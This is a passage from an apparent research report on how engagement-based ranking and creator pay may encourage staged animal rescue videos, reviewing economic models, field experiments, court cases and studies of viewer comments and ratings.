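In the last row, viewers don't notice the trick, or notice and don't mind. The creator then needs no quality at all, and the video costs a third of what it costs when viewers insist on as much quality as trickery. This report, not Immorlica and colleagues, added this case to cover staged cruelty, by letting the tolerance t in their formulas grow without limit.

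Even a staged video takes some real work, such as holding the camera steady, and the cost of 0.2 is invented. But the costs keep the same order for any value below 1, which puts honest rescuers at a disadvantage. If the top place is worth 8, a creator who refuses to stage anything would have to spend more than that to win it, while one who stages everything makes 6.

Quality also no longer rises with tricks, because creators added it only to keep viewers from leaving. Raising the cost of tricks can't lower quality, since there isn't any, but it does reduce the number of tricks. With a prize of 1, a creator will use at most 5 units of tricks if each costs 0.2, and at most 2 if each costs 0.5. If the cost rises above 1, he gives up tricks and competes on quality. So when viewers can't see the cruelty, making tricks more expensive helps, and showing creators which tricks work does harm. Publishing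 the ranking formula does this harm if it makes it easier to work out which kinds of distress keep people watching.

The model shows that a lot depends on how well viewers detect staging and whether they do anything about it, but both questions need empirical evidence to answer.

### Specialists follow the audience

Immorlica and colleagues leave out subject matter, which creators also choose. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2025) model that choice in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*. Recommender systems use lists of numbers to match content to users. Each position in a list, called an embedded feature, stands for some dimension of taste. In the model, a creator divides a fixed amount of effort among these features. The more closely the content matches a user's tastes, the more likely the system is to show it to them and the more engagement the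 creator earns.

In the model's equilibrium, every creator puts all their effort into a single feature. A closer match makes the system more likely to show the content and increases engagement once it is shown. Doubling the match therefore more than doubles the payoff in the simpler version of the model, and creators who spread their effort over several features do worse than those who concentrate it.

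The subject a creator chooses depends on the size of its audience and the number of rivals. Suppose 700 viewers care only about animals, 300 care only about cooking, and there are ten creators. Seven will make animal videos and three will make cooking videos, which gives each of them 100 viewers. A cooking creator who switched to animals would share 700 viewers with seven others and get about 88. If the audience for animals grows, creators switch to animal videos until each creator has about the same number of viewers again.

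Acharya and colleagues then simulated creators competing for users, whose tastes came from three sets of real ratings. One set held 100,000 film ratings from 943 people. The researchers varied how strictly the system matched content to users' tastes. When it showed content almost at random, all the creators concentrated on the most popular feature. They spread out across many features when it almost always showed people their closest match. Both users and creators did best under the strictest matching.

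For most subjects this is good news, because precise recommendations help people with unusual tastes find someone who caters to them. The same mechanism would draw creators into animal rescue in proportion to demand, but Acharya and colleagues don't model the limited supply of real emergencies. Embedded features also may not correspond to genres a person would recognise, so "animal rescue" may not be the single choice that the example suggests.

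### Attention as a wage

In these models, the platform follows a fixed rule and creators react to it. A platform that understood this would presumably choose its rule with their reactions in mind. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) work out what an advertising-funded platform would do.

Creators can turn attention into money, largely through sponsors. Sponsored content is forecast to provide 59% of American creators' social media revenue in 2026, and payments from platforms only about 24%. A platform can therefore reward a creator just by sending viewers. But viewers' time is limited, and the platform also wants to use it for advertisements.

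Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform shows a pottery video to ten people who don't care about pottery, and each loses 1 unit of value by watching. The larger audience encourages the potter to work harder, and the next video is worth 0.2 units more to each of 100 pottery fans. The fans gain 20 units in total, twice what the ten viewers lost. The platform can turn some of that gain into revenue by showing the fans more advertisements before they leave. Chen and colleagues call recommendations like those made to the ten viewers attention subsidies, and prove that the best rule for the platform includes them.

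The best rule also has an "attention cliff". Creators below a certain level of ability get no viewers, while those just above it get a substantial audience. The rule gives no one a tiny audience, because that would inspire only a tiny effort, and the result wouldn't be worth watching. Creators a little above the cliff reach people who are interested in their subject. The most capable creators also reach people who aren't, and some of them reach everybody.

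Attention subsidies don't necessarily exploit viewers. If the platform knew exactly how much each viewer valued good content and how able each creator was, it would recommend the same things as a planner who cared only about viewers and showed no advertisements. More realistically, the platform lacks this information, so it includes fewer creators than the planner would and gives none of them more exposure than the planner would.

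In Chen and colleagues' model, a platform that can also pay cash does so mainly for the most able creators, because sending them even more viewers would be an inefficient reward. The platform also relies more on cash as advertising becomes more profitable, because viewers' time is then too valuable to give away to creators as a reward. Changing the rewards to discourage harm is a separate design problem.

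For staged rescues, the model's weak point is its assumption that the platform can observe quality. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that platforms test new content on small groups of viewers and infer its quality from how they engage. Creators in their model can't game engagement, so it is a reliable guide to quality. If creators can raise engagement by staging rescues, the platform will mistake staging for talent and subsidise it. The attention cliff would make this worse, because a creator just below the threshold could gain an entire audience with one small trick.

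### What the models leave out

None of these models includes anyone in the animal's position. Subtracting the animal's suffering from total welfare in the model of Immorlica and colleagues would lower the total but wouldn't change what any creator does, because a creator's profit depends only on the chance of winning and the cost of the video.

Economists who study harmful content usually mean content that harms viewers. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) argue that a platform funded by advertising can profit from showing such content if it makes people stay longer. They find that a subscription model removes this incentive because users won't pay as much for a platform that harms them, except when people's reasons for joining depend on who else is there. Subscriptions wouldn't protect the animals in staged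 rescues, because a subscriber who enjoys the videos and believes they are real has no reason to pay less.

The models also leave out creators' scruples. In Immorlica and colleagues' version, all creators face the same costs, whereas most people wouldn't hurt a puppy for any amount of advertising revenue. Even so, a decent majority may not keep the problem small. Suppose viewers don't notice tricks, the prize is 1, and a unit of engagement costs 1 to produce through quality but 0.2 through tricks. If only one creator is willing to use tricks, the others won't go above an engagement of 1, because that would cost more than the prize. The unscrupulous creator can beat them for slightly more than 0.2 and keep nearly 0.8. If several creators were willing, competition among them would wipe out the profit. Other people's decency therefore makes staging more profitable for those who will do it. It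 also reduces how much staging they need to do, because a lone cheat never needs more than about 1 unit of tricks, while two competing cheats may use as many as 5.

Another simplification is that creators know how the ranking works. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that real creators can change their content but can't tell exactly how the software will represent the change. Many act on beliefs instead. According to research reviewed in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators moderate comments, some creators adjust what they make because they think algorithms favour provocative material. Some leave inappropriate comments under their posts because they expect the activity to help. If these beliefs are wrong, creators may do harm that the ranking doesn't reward.

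Creators who don't know how a ranking works can still copy whoever is winning. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *CHASE* with written documents ranked by a language model. In each of 20 rounds, a program identified the features that best distinguished the top tenth of documents from the rest, such as length or the number of statistics. A second language model then rewrote just under a third of the others to resemble the winners. In all six subject areas, resembling the winners became a poorer sign of quality, as judged by a third model. The correlation between resemblance and quality fell only slightly, by 0.07 on average, and average quality hardly fell in several areas and rose in one. In three areas, the researchers also tried rewriting toward randomly chosen features. The correlation then fell much less or not at all, so copying the winners seems to be responsible for the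 drop.

Rewriting a document is very different from filming an animal, but imitation could matter more for rescue videos than for most others. A creator who sees a cooking video do well can cook the same dish, but one who sees a genuine rescue do well can't count on finding an animal in danger, so the surest way to copy the video is to stage it. Staging could therefore spread even if every video at the top of the feed were real and none of the imitators knew anything about ranking formulas.

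*Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) models creators whose effort improves other people's content as well as their own. Honest rescuers may similarly help dishonest ones by teaching viewers to trust and enjoy rescue videos. Exposed fakes would weaken that trust and enjoyment, and could cost honest rescuers some of their donations.

It is hard to find out which of these omissions matter most. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) proposes using a model of creators' behaviour to audit a ranking system before its release, but notes that researchers can rarely test such models because almost all platforms are private and give academics little access.

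## How strong is the evidence that ranking causes the harm?

Game theory can show how ranking by engagement might lead creators to stage rescues. Showing that it does requires evidence for each link in a causal chain, and there is less evidence for the later links.

| Link | Creators in general | Staged rescues |
|---|---|---|
| A platform changes how it ranks or pays | Very strong | Very strong, since the same rules apply |
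| Creators notice | Strong | Likely, but little direct evidence |
| Creators change what they make | Strong for pay, moderate for likes, weaker for ranking | No direct study |
| Some of the change involves real harm | A few court cases | Real harm in some cases, with no proven tie to a rule |
| Without the rule, there would have been less harm | Weak | Almost none |

Most of the good research is about pay or likes, which outsiders can observe more easily than ranking. Ranking affects both by influencing how many people see a video, but a study of pay is only indirect evidence about ranking.

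### Do creators notice?

Platforms usually announce changes in pay because creators can only respond to rewards they know about. In January 2026, X more than doubled the pool of money it shares with creators, according to PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers $1M for top article* (2026). Tubefilter's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* (2026) describes how X began replacing revenue sharing in September with a programme that rewards original content. X has also cut payouts for clickbait without publicly defining the term, according to TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem*. These news reports don't measure how creators responded, and the effects of changes made so close together would be hard to separate.

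Changes in ranking are less visible, but creators work hard to guess what a platform favors. In *Advertising as governance*, Joseph and Bishop (2024) studied how people on YouTube talk about the company's dependence on advertisers. Commentators complained that YouTube cared more about advertisers than about creators, while business-advice channels told creators to look for an audience that buys things.

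Beliefs about an algorithm don't always change behaviour, though. In the survey behind *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, 584 creators imagined receiving a hateful comment and rated three ways of handling it. They thought replying would help them most with the recommendation algorithm. But this belief didn't predict what they said they would do, whereas concern for their emotional safety and public image did. Handling a comment is a much smaller decision than choosing what to film, so this is only weak evidence against the assumption that creators do whatever they think the algorithm rewards.

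### Paying writers by the click

The best experiment on tying creators' income to attention took place at a Kenyan news site. Its freelance writers chose their own subjects and normally earned 100 shillings, about a dollar, per published article. In *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 146 of them either to keep that rate or to be paid according to their articles' pageviews. The experiment ran for five months from September 2017, and the writers didn't know they were part of an experiment.

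Compared with the other group, those on the pay-per-click contract increased the share of their articles about politics by 33 percentage points and reduced the share of local reporting by 19 points. Their headlines had 17% fewer positive words, and the text of their articles was 58% more negative. The evidence that their articles also became more toxic, meaning hateful, harassing or profane, was weaker. Each of their articles drew about three times as many pageviews.

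They also published 74% fewer articles and spent more time preparing their work each day. Most of the drop in output came from writers who disliked risk. Paying for attention can therefore lead to fewer but more attention-grabbing pieces. If something similar happened with rescue videos, a larger share of them might be staged without the total number of staged rescues going up.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that more sensational writers chose the pay-per-click contract. The timing may have exaggerated the shift towards politics, because the experiment began a few weeks after a disputed presidential election that was due to be repeated in October. The experiment is strong evidence that creators change their subject and tone for money, but it can't show how many would do something cruel, because writing about politics didn't require them to hurt anyone.

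### Creators who lost their pay

YouTube's partner programme gives creators a share of advertising revenue. In 2017, advertisers boycotted the site because their advertisements appeared beside hate speech, an episode known as the "Adpocalypse". In February 2018, YouTube restricted the programme to channels with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year. Existing members below either threshold lost their advertising income.

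Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, compared German creators just below the subscriber threshold with others just above it. A channel with 950 subscribers is much like one with 1,050, so any sudden difference in behaviour at the threshold probably comes from the rule. Among 484 creators with 900 to 1,200 subscribers, the two groups behaved alike before the change. In the six months after it, those who lost access uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month, a large effect given the whole-sample average of 3.2. They also seemed to cover fewer topics, judging by their keywords.

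Money probably explains only part of this. YouTube said that 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the past year. The most experienced creators cut back the most, which is part of why Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think creators also minded losing their status as partners. About 46% of the creators they first tracked were gone from YouTube by late 2020. The main analysis leaves them out, but a statistical correction for their absence didn't change the results.

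More advertising money doesn't always push creators towards whatever is most popular. YouTube used to allow only one advertising break in videos shorter than ten minutes, but any number in longer ones. Many creators didn't know this until November 2015, when a new tool made it obvious. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, compared creators who then started making longer videos with those who didn't. Creators who care about money might be especially quick to lengthen their videos, so Kerkhof based the estimate on how close each creator's videos were to ten minutes before the tool appeared.

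Across about a million German videos, the chance that a creator covered a mainstream subject fell by 20 percentage points, or about half. Kerkhof's explanation is that advertisements put viewers off, so creators who cover the same thing as everyone else lose viewers when they add more, which gives them a reason to find a niche. On a Chinese blogging platform, by contrast, a share of advertising revenue moved writers towards popular topics, but the advertisements there didn't interrupt reading. It is therefore hard to predict which way a payment rule will push creators just from knowing that it involves advertising.

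### Newcomers

A reward can also change what gets made if it attracts new people. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, and in May 2025 it began paying between 5 and 50 yuan for eligible corrections it had approved. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* that users then wrote about 77 corrections a day, up from 17, compared with the 32 projected from the earlier trend. The number of new contributors was 68% above the projection from its own earlier trend, while the quality of the corrections, as rated by a language model, was about as projected.

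Lin and colleagues had no comparison group, so other events that spring may have contributed. But newcomers probably matter a lot for staged rescues. A reward could increase cruelty by drawing in the few people willing to hurt an animal, even if it changed no existing creator's mind. Studies that follow the same creators over time would miss this effect.

### Likes and attention without pay

Social approval has a similar but smaller effect. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone got twice as many likes and shares as usual for expressing outrage, they expressed about 2–3% more of it the next day they tweeted. The analysis accounted for how much each person tweeted and for feedback on their other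 posts, but outside events could have affected both the feedback and the outrage.

To test cause and effect, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and tried to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes, and people chose it more often as they went on, even if they had first seen an entirely neutral feed. This shows that people can quickly learn what gets rewarded, but not how much they care about likes in ordinary life, because the experimenters had given them an incentive to collect likes.

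Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, measured how much people post rather than what they post. On Reddit, where most users are anonymous and the site doesn't pay them, people whose posts did unusually well wrote 183% more posts a day over the following month. The figure for TikTok was 190%, although some of those users may have hoped to earn money. The first few signs of approval mattered most. On Reddit, the 200 upvotes after the first 20 added only modestly to the effect.

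Srinivasan also used bots to add comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts. Getting three comments led people to post 15% more over the next week. Getting six had no effect on average, partly because other users disliked these comments more and were more likely to accuse the accounts of being bots. These results suggest that cutting off a creator's pay would leave some of the incentive in place, as long as the videos still had an audience.

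Experiments on ranking itself need a platform's cooperation. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues stopped a large video platform from recommending some very popular creators to a random group of users, to study the effect on production. Hu, Huang and Zhang ran two experiments on how a short-video platform divides viewers between stars and small creators. Both teams varied exposure according to popularity, so neither tested whether ranking leads creators to make harmful content.

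### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-known account of a ranking change altering what people make comes from Facebook's own documents on its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". The new formula gave one point for a like and thirty for a substantial comment. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) described how publishers and politicians responded.

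That autumn, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now doing best. One example, a list of things white people were supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn thousands of comments, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals were struggling. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

Political parties in Europe made similar complaints to Facebook's researchers. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm.

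This account covers more of the causal chain than any of the experiments. Facebook changed its ranking, professional creators noticed, and some of them said they changed what they published because of it. But publishers and parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output rather than a count of posts. Polish politics was also bitterly divided for other reasons. BuzzFeed's trouble with animal posts suggests that rewarding comments doesn't help every kind of animal video. Such a formula might help a staged rescue that starts an argument but not one that quietly moves people.

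### When a video hurts someone

Changing the tone of a post is much less serious than hurting someone, but a few people have done harm to make videos. In Minnesota in June 2017, a woman killed her boyfriend while filming a stunt for their YouTube channel. He had persuaded her to fire a powerful pistol at a thick book he was holding against his chest. She pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and his aunt told a local television station that he had wanted more viewers. The channel was small, so the couple were seeking success they hadn't yet had. A recommender system may encourage people like them by making others successful, but nothing in the case shows that this happened.

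A case in Maryland is closer to staged rescues, because the people harmed were children who had little choice. Their parents, who had over 750,000 subscribers, filmed "pranks" that left the children screaming and crying. In 2017 the couple lost custody of two of their five children, and a court sentenced them to five years' probation for child neglect. The father said in a television interview that each video had to be crazier than the last. The case is good evidence of harm and of escalation for an audience, but nobody tested whether the parents would have behaved better under a different ranking system.

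Rewards can also change what creators make without increasing harm. In 2023, TikTok announced a scheme that paid creators for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the scheme took effect. The proportion of long videos rose from 0.39% to 1.03%, but the proportion of videos about conspiracy theories stayed about the same. Creators seem to have responded to the scheme by making more long videos.

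Attention doesn't always turn into income either. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) found that, among controversial YouTube creators, toxic comments went with higher engagement but less monetisation. Advertisers may well avoid angry audiences, but they have much less reason to avoid the audience for a staged rescue, which looks wholesome to anyone who believes it. Staged rescues may therefore escape the loss of income that limits other kinds of harmful content.

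The Virginia conviction and the injured dogs in Mityana leave little doubt that people have hurt animals in staged rescues. It is harder to tell whether ranking contributed to that harm.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Perhaps people simply love watching animals being saved. They did before any software ranked videos, and they would still look for such videos through search, friends or television without recommender systems. On this view, a recommender system only delivers what viewers already want, so it isn't to blame for the harm.

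The Kenyan experiment is some evidence against this. Both groups wrote for the same site and the same readers, yet the writers paid by the click devoted a much larger share of their articles to politics. This suggests that creators can respond to a change in reward even when demand stays the same. But the experiment changed pay rather than ranking, and a platform that ranked by date would also reward popular subjects to some extent. Viewers' tastes probably explain why the reward exists, and ranking may affect how large it is and who can get it.

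Donations and a lack of work may be enough to explain the harm in Mityana. Young men with few ways of earning money found that foreigners would send them dollars for injured dogs. The money didn't come from the platforms, so the men didn't need millions of views to earn it. The shelter owner who spoke to the BBC's undercover reporters claimed that others had stopped cutting dogs when donors stopped giving. If so, they were responding to donors rather than to a ranking formula.

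Donations are the most convincing rival explanation for Mityana. Unemployment can't explain much by itself, because many towns have it without any trade in injured dogs, but donations explain both the motive and the form of the videos. They explain staged rescues elsewhere less well, since campaigners found appeals for money in only about a fifth of the content they collected in 2024. Donations also don't rule out a role for ranking, because the men had to reach people abroad who had never heard of them. It is not known how many donors first saw an appeal because TikTok or Facebook recommended it, and how many because a friend or an activist shared it. If most came through friends and activists, ranking would matter little in Mityana.

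Some people film cruelty without any incentive from a recommender system. In 2023, a BBC investigation exposed a network whose members paid people in Indonesia directly to torture baby monkeys on camera. The members requested what they wanted to see and shared the videos in private groups on Telegram, a messaging app. The BBC reported that the network began on YouTube, so an open platform may have helped its members find each other.

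That trade is a poor guide to staged rescues, though, because its customers wanted to see cruelty. Most people who watch a staged rescue want to see kindness, so its makers need a steady supply of unsuspecting strangers. A recommender system, unlike a private group of insiders, is very good at finding them.

Finally, people staged animal scenes for profit long before recommender systems. In *White Wilderness*, a 1958 Disney documentary that won an Academy Award, lemmings appear to throw themselves into the sea. A Canadian television investigation found in 1982 that the filmmakers had brought the animals in and driven them off a cliff above a river.

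The lemming footage shows that people with an audience and a budget will stage scenes without engagement ranking, but it doesn't refute the claim that ranking increases the amount of staging. A stronger objection is that phones with cameras, free video hosting and online payments all spread at about the same time as engagement ranking. Any of them could have turned an occasional trick by film crews into something thousands of people can do at home. Even proof that staged rescues have increased since 2010 wouldn't show which of these changes caused the increase.

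The least supported step in the argument about staged rescues is the last one, that a different ranking would have led to less harm. Testing it would require a comparison, such as how many staged rescues similar creators uploaded before and after a change in ranking. The campaign groups' counts can't be used for this because they depend so heavily on how long people searched and where. There is also a gap earlier in the argument, because nobody seems to have systematically asked people who stage rescues what they know about ranking and whether it influences them.

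### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader doubt in a comment on the essay by Vendrov and Nixon. The essay had listed harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation among the side effects of recommender systems, and Shah went through the four sources it linked to. Two were news articles, which he ignores on principle. One was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was about phones, whose effects might have nothing to do with recommendations. He wasn't convinced either way about whether there was a major problem.

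One of the essay's authors replied that they had come to the same view of the evidence over the past year. In October 2021, they added the note conceding that the evidence was weak, but maintained that their main argument didn't depend on it.

Shah was objecting to claims about harm to users, and the essay said little about what creators make. The evidence about what creators make is better now, because the Kenyan experiment, the YouTube studies and Brady and colleagues' work have come out since. His rule about news articles seems too strict, because it would exclude much of what is known about staged rescues. Hidden-camera footage of a shelter owner explaining how to fake an injection is good evidence about that shelter, whoever publishes it. But a reporter in one town can't find out what would have happened there under another ranking system, so Shah's doubt about the weakest link, whether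 ranking caused the harm, still stands.

Shah also argued that without a clear problem to solve, it is very hard to know whether a change to a recommender system will do good or harm. Staged rescues are a clear problem, but the effect of any particular change is uncertain. Giving comments less weight in the ranking might reduce the reach of the most shocking videos, but it might also push their makers towards direct appeals for money, which can give them a reason to leave an injured animal untreated, as in Mityana.

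## Do viewers' reactions tell the system that something is wrong?

A recommender system could learn to rank staged rescues lower even if no one at the company knew what a staged rescue was. For that to happen, viewers would have to reliably notice the staging, object to it, and react in a way that counts against the video. As dislikes and reports built up, the videos' scores would fall, and creators would have less reason to make more.

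### How people reacted to 241 fake rescues

The most direct evidence comes from Harrington and colleagues' *The viewer doesn't always seem to care* (2023). Between May and July 2021 they searched YouTube with two phrases, then added similar videos from a database run by Asia for Animals, for a total of 241 videos with clear signs of cruelty and strong evidence of staging. The sample probably overlaps a good deal with World Animal Protection's 181 videos from the same year, and two of the paper's four authors have worked for that charity.

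A program collected each video's public statistics. According to the dataset Harrington and colleagues published in 2022, the researchers also downloaded the comments on five of the videos, each with more than 1,000 comments. They listed the most common words and emojis and scored them as positive or negative.

Harrington and colleagues found little evidence that viewers disliked the videos. The comments were mixed, both on whether the rescues were fake and on the animals' welfare. They concluded that many viewers "cannot identify (or are not concerned by)" welfare problems on social media, and questioned whether platforms should rely on viewers to watch for them.

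The evidence from comments is weaker than the evidence from dislikes because it rests on word counts from five very popular videos. Someone who writes "cruel" may mean the rescuer or the python, and "poor thing" could come from a viewer who realizes the rescue is staged or from one who believes it. The researchers kept only videos with strong evidence of staging, so these were fairly obvious fakes, and viewers would presumably be worse at spotting a carefully made one.

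Viewers who don't object to a staged rescue may not realize it is staged, or they may not care. The difference matters because viewers who were fooled might object if someone told them. Word counts can't separate these two groups. Euronews (2023) reported that many comments under fake rescues thank or encourage the rescuer, which suggests that many viewers are fooled.

### What happened when the facts spread

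Comments can change as people learn more about a video. For *Tickled to Death*, Nekaris, Campbell and colleagues (2013) read all 12,411 comments on a YouTube video of someone tickling a pet slow loris, a small primate threatened by the wildlife trade. The animal's behaviour in the video indicates stress, as Riddle and MacKay (2020) point out in *Social Media Contexts Moderate Perceptions of Animals*, but many viewers found the video adorable.

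The comments covered 33 months. At first, about a quarter of the people commenting each month wanted a loris of their own, but in most months about a tenth did. More people began to mention that traders pull out lorises' teeth, but mentions of the animal's venomous bite showed no clear trend, and the use of lorises in traditional medicine hardly came up.

Some of this information came from outside YouTube. In March 2011, Nekaris and a co-author wrote a Wikipedia page on loris conservation, and in January 2012 the BBC showed a documentary on the subject. After the documentary aired, 13.3% of new comments mentioned it, and the share of people who wanted a loris fell again. Wired magazine, which had posted the most popular copy of the video, took it down soon afterwards.

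This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. About 92% of commenters wrote only one comment, so the later comments came mostly from different people. The change was also slow. Wired's copy had 9.3 million views by the time it came down, and another copy went from about 770,000 views in February 2012 to nearly 4 million by June 2013.

The two months when the new information appeared also had significantly more comments than the other months. A second loris video went viral in the first of those months, so conservation messages explain only part of the increase. Still, software that counted comments without interpreting them would have recorded the protest as growing interest in the video.

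Knowing about the problem helps viewers less with staged rescues than with videos of pet lorises. Once people know that lorises make unsuitable pets, they can apply this to any video of a pet loris, but someone who knows that people stage rescues still has to work out whether a particular rescue is real.

### Why comment sections look friendlier than viewers are

Two larger studies of animals in captivity found mostly approving comments. In *Is YouTube promoting the exotic pet trade?*, Moloney, Tuke and colleagues (2021) used software to score the sentiment of comments on 346 videos of captive or pet wild cats and primates, each with at least a million views. The typical comment was positive for most species. Slow loris videos were an exception, perhaps because viewers had learned the facts about lorises, though the sample included only seven videos of pygmy lorises. When a video showed fear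 or aggression between animals or towards people, the words in the comments were negative on balance but the emojis were positive. A platform could therefore draw opposite conclusions about such a video depending on whether it measured words or emojis.

Harrington, Elwin and D'Cruze (2025), in *Viewer perceptions (and misperceptions) of animal-visitor interactions with big cats and crocodilians*, scored the sentiment of 190,146 comments on 78 videos of visitor attractions. They found that 52% were positive and 19% negative, and that positive comments outnumbered negative ones on 73 of the videos. "Drugged" was one of the most common words under videos of tiger attractions in Thailand, but most of the comments with a clear tone on those videos were still positive. An average sentiment score would hide an allegation of drugging that a vet or a moderator would want to know about immediately.

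Some people also hide their doubts. Riddle and MacKay showed 211 American adults a mock Facebook page that either supported or opposed keeping monkeys as pets, and asked what they would write on it. People who saw the supportive page were much more likely to phrase their doubts gently, for example by calling the monkey cute before asking whether it would make a good pet. One participant admitted to writing a nice message while thinking getting a monkey would be silly. Another would have felt bad about posting the only negative comment. A viewer who suspects that a rescue is staged, and sees hundreds of people thanking the rescuer, may well be just as reluctant to object.

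Creators can influence viewers' reactions too. *The influence of background music and narrative setting on anthropomorphic judgements* found that people thought a killer whale was happy when they heard happy music and sad when they heard sad music. *Framing of visual content shown on popular social media* (Ballejo, Plaza and Lambertucci, 2021) found that videos of vultures and livestock were more likely to attract negative comments if they included farmers talking about their losses. The framing of a staged rescue is very effective because it presents the person responsible for the danger as the hero.

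### Ratings do contain some information

The closest test of whether customer ratings reflect harm to animals comes from tourism. In *The Customer Isn't Always Right*, Moorhouse, Dahlsjö and colleagues (2015) scored animal welfare at 24 types of wildlife attraction from −3 to +3. They then compared the scores with 51,308 TripAdvisor reviews of the 15 types that had enough reviews. After they excluded middling reviews, complaints about welfare or conservation made up an average of 20.5% of reviews for the types with the worst welfare score and 1.9% for those with the best.

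So some visitors did notice problems, although about four in five were happy even with the worst attractions. What they noticed probably depended on how visible the harm was. Elephant parks and captive dolphin attractions both scored −2 for welfare, but complaints made up 12.8% of reviews for the elephant parks and only 3.5% for the dolphins. Moorhouse and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to judge conditions in an unfamiliar marine setting. These visitors had at least been there in person, whereas someone watching a rescue video sees only what the creator chose to film.

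A weak signal can still be useful to a platform with a very large audience. With a million views, it could easily tell a complaint rate of 2% from one of 1%. But complaints would also rise for genuine footage of a badly injured animal, and stay low for a skilfully staged rescue. If the platform ranked videos lower whenever they drew complaints, creators would have a reason to hide the cruelty better as well as to stop.

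### When an objection counts as engagement

*Societal Perception of Animal Videos on Social Media* (Stumpf, Herbrandt and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 3,246 people, mostly in German-speaking countries, about how they respond to animal suffering in videos. Nearly 46% said they could often recognise it. Some 62.5% said they had criticised or disliked such a video at some point, and 50.7% said they had reported one.

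These figures are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary viewers. The researchers recruited partly through animal welfare organisations, 86.5% of participants were women, and 43.5% worked with animals or hoped to. The survey didn't include any videos, so it measured participants' confidence rather than their skill. Many said they recognised a contented animal by signs such as wagging its tail or not running away, but a stressed animal may do the same.

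Stumpf and colleagues warn that critical comments and dislikes backfire, because every interaction "feeds" the algorithm. In *How to identify fake animal rescue content on social media*, the campaign group Animal Survival International similarly advises people not to share a suspicious video, even to criticise it.

On YouTube, at least, disliking a video seems to count against it rather than help it spread. YouTube tells users that dislikes and the "Not interested" button help it decide what to avoid recommending. Commenting or sharing is riskier, because YouTube lists both among the kinds of engagement it considers and doesn't mention there that it treats an angry comment differently from an admiring one.

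Under the invented weights used earlier to compare Video A and Video B, an objection could backfire. A comment was worth 10 points and a report −100, so one report cancelled ten comments. If fewer than one in ten angry commenters also reported the video, their comments and reports would together raise its score. Sharing the video with a warning would add another 20 points and bring it new viewers.

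Reporting a video without commenting is therefore the safer choice for someone who wants it to spread less. But if everyone who recognised a fake did this, the comment section would be left to people thanking the rescuer, and other viewers would lose a source of information. Under the loris video, for instance, commenters posted facts about the animal's plight that the video left out.

### A sincere five out of five

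Platforms know that clicks and watch time are poor measures of what people want, and some now ask viewers directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking model that learns from viewer surveys, which the company says has improved engagement, retention and satisfaction. Meta asks viewers "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). YouTube describes satisfaction as whether viewers enjoy a video, and measures it with surveys, likes and dislikes.

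These surveys should help with misleading thumbnails, which annoy viewers, but they are much less useful for staged rescues, which viewers may have loved. vidIQ's *YouTube Algorithm Guide*, from a company that sells tools to creators, reports that YouTube's survey lets people describe a video they enjoyed as "inspiring" or "life-changing". Someone who believes a staged rescue is real could sincerely choose either.

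Suppose 1,000 people rate a staged rescue from 1 to 5. The 900 who believe it give it a 5 and the 100 who see through it give it a 1, so it averages 4.6. If a genuine video of a vet at work, which is slower and less dramatic, averages 4.3, ranking by satisfaction would put the fake first unless more than 17.5% of its viewers saw through it.

Asking more people, or asking them more often, wouldn't fix this. Even a perfect measure of each viewer's enjoyment would reveal the harm only to the extent that viewers knew about it and cared. A company could ask about the harm directly, such as whether viewers thought anyone had mistreated the animal, but viewers who had been fooled would still answer incorrectly.

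Personalisation could make the ratings even less informative. If the 100 sceptics stop getting this creator's videos and the 900 believers keep getting them, the next staged rescue will average 5. The sceptics' feedback would improve their own feeds, but it would also remove the people most likely to complain from the audience.

### What labels and education could achieve

The loris comments and the TripAdvisor reviews both suggest that some people object when they understand what is happening to an animal. People also seem to want help understanding it. In the survey by Stumpf and colleagues, 91.8% of those who answered the question wanted warning labels on videos that show animal suffering.

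Someone must identify a video as staged before the platform can label it, and the platform could then stop recommending it instead. Labels make more sense when a moderator suspects a video is staged but can't prove it. A platform could also put a general notice on every rescue video, though this would do some harm to honest rescuers. Instagram has shown warnings on certain animal-related hashtags since 2017, but Stumpf and colleagues note that these warnings don't address suffering hidden in videos that seem funny.

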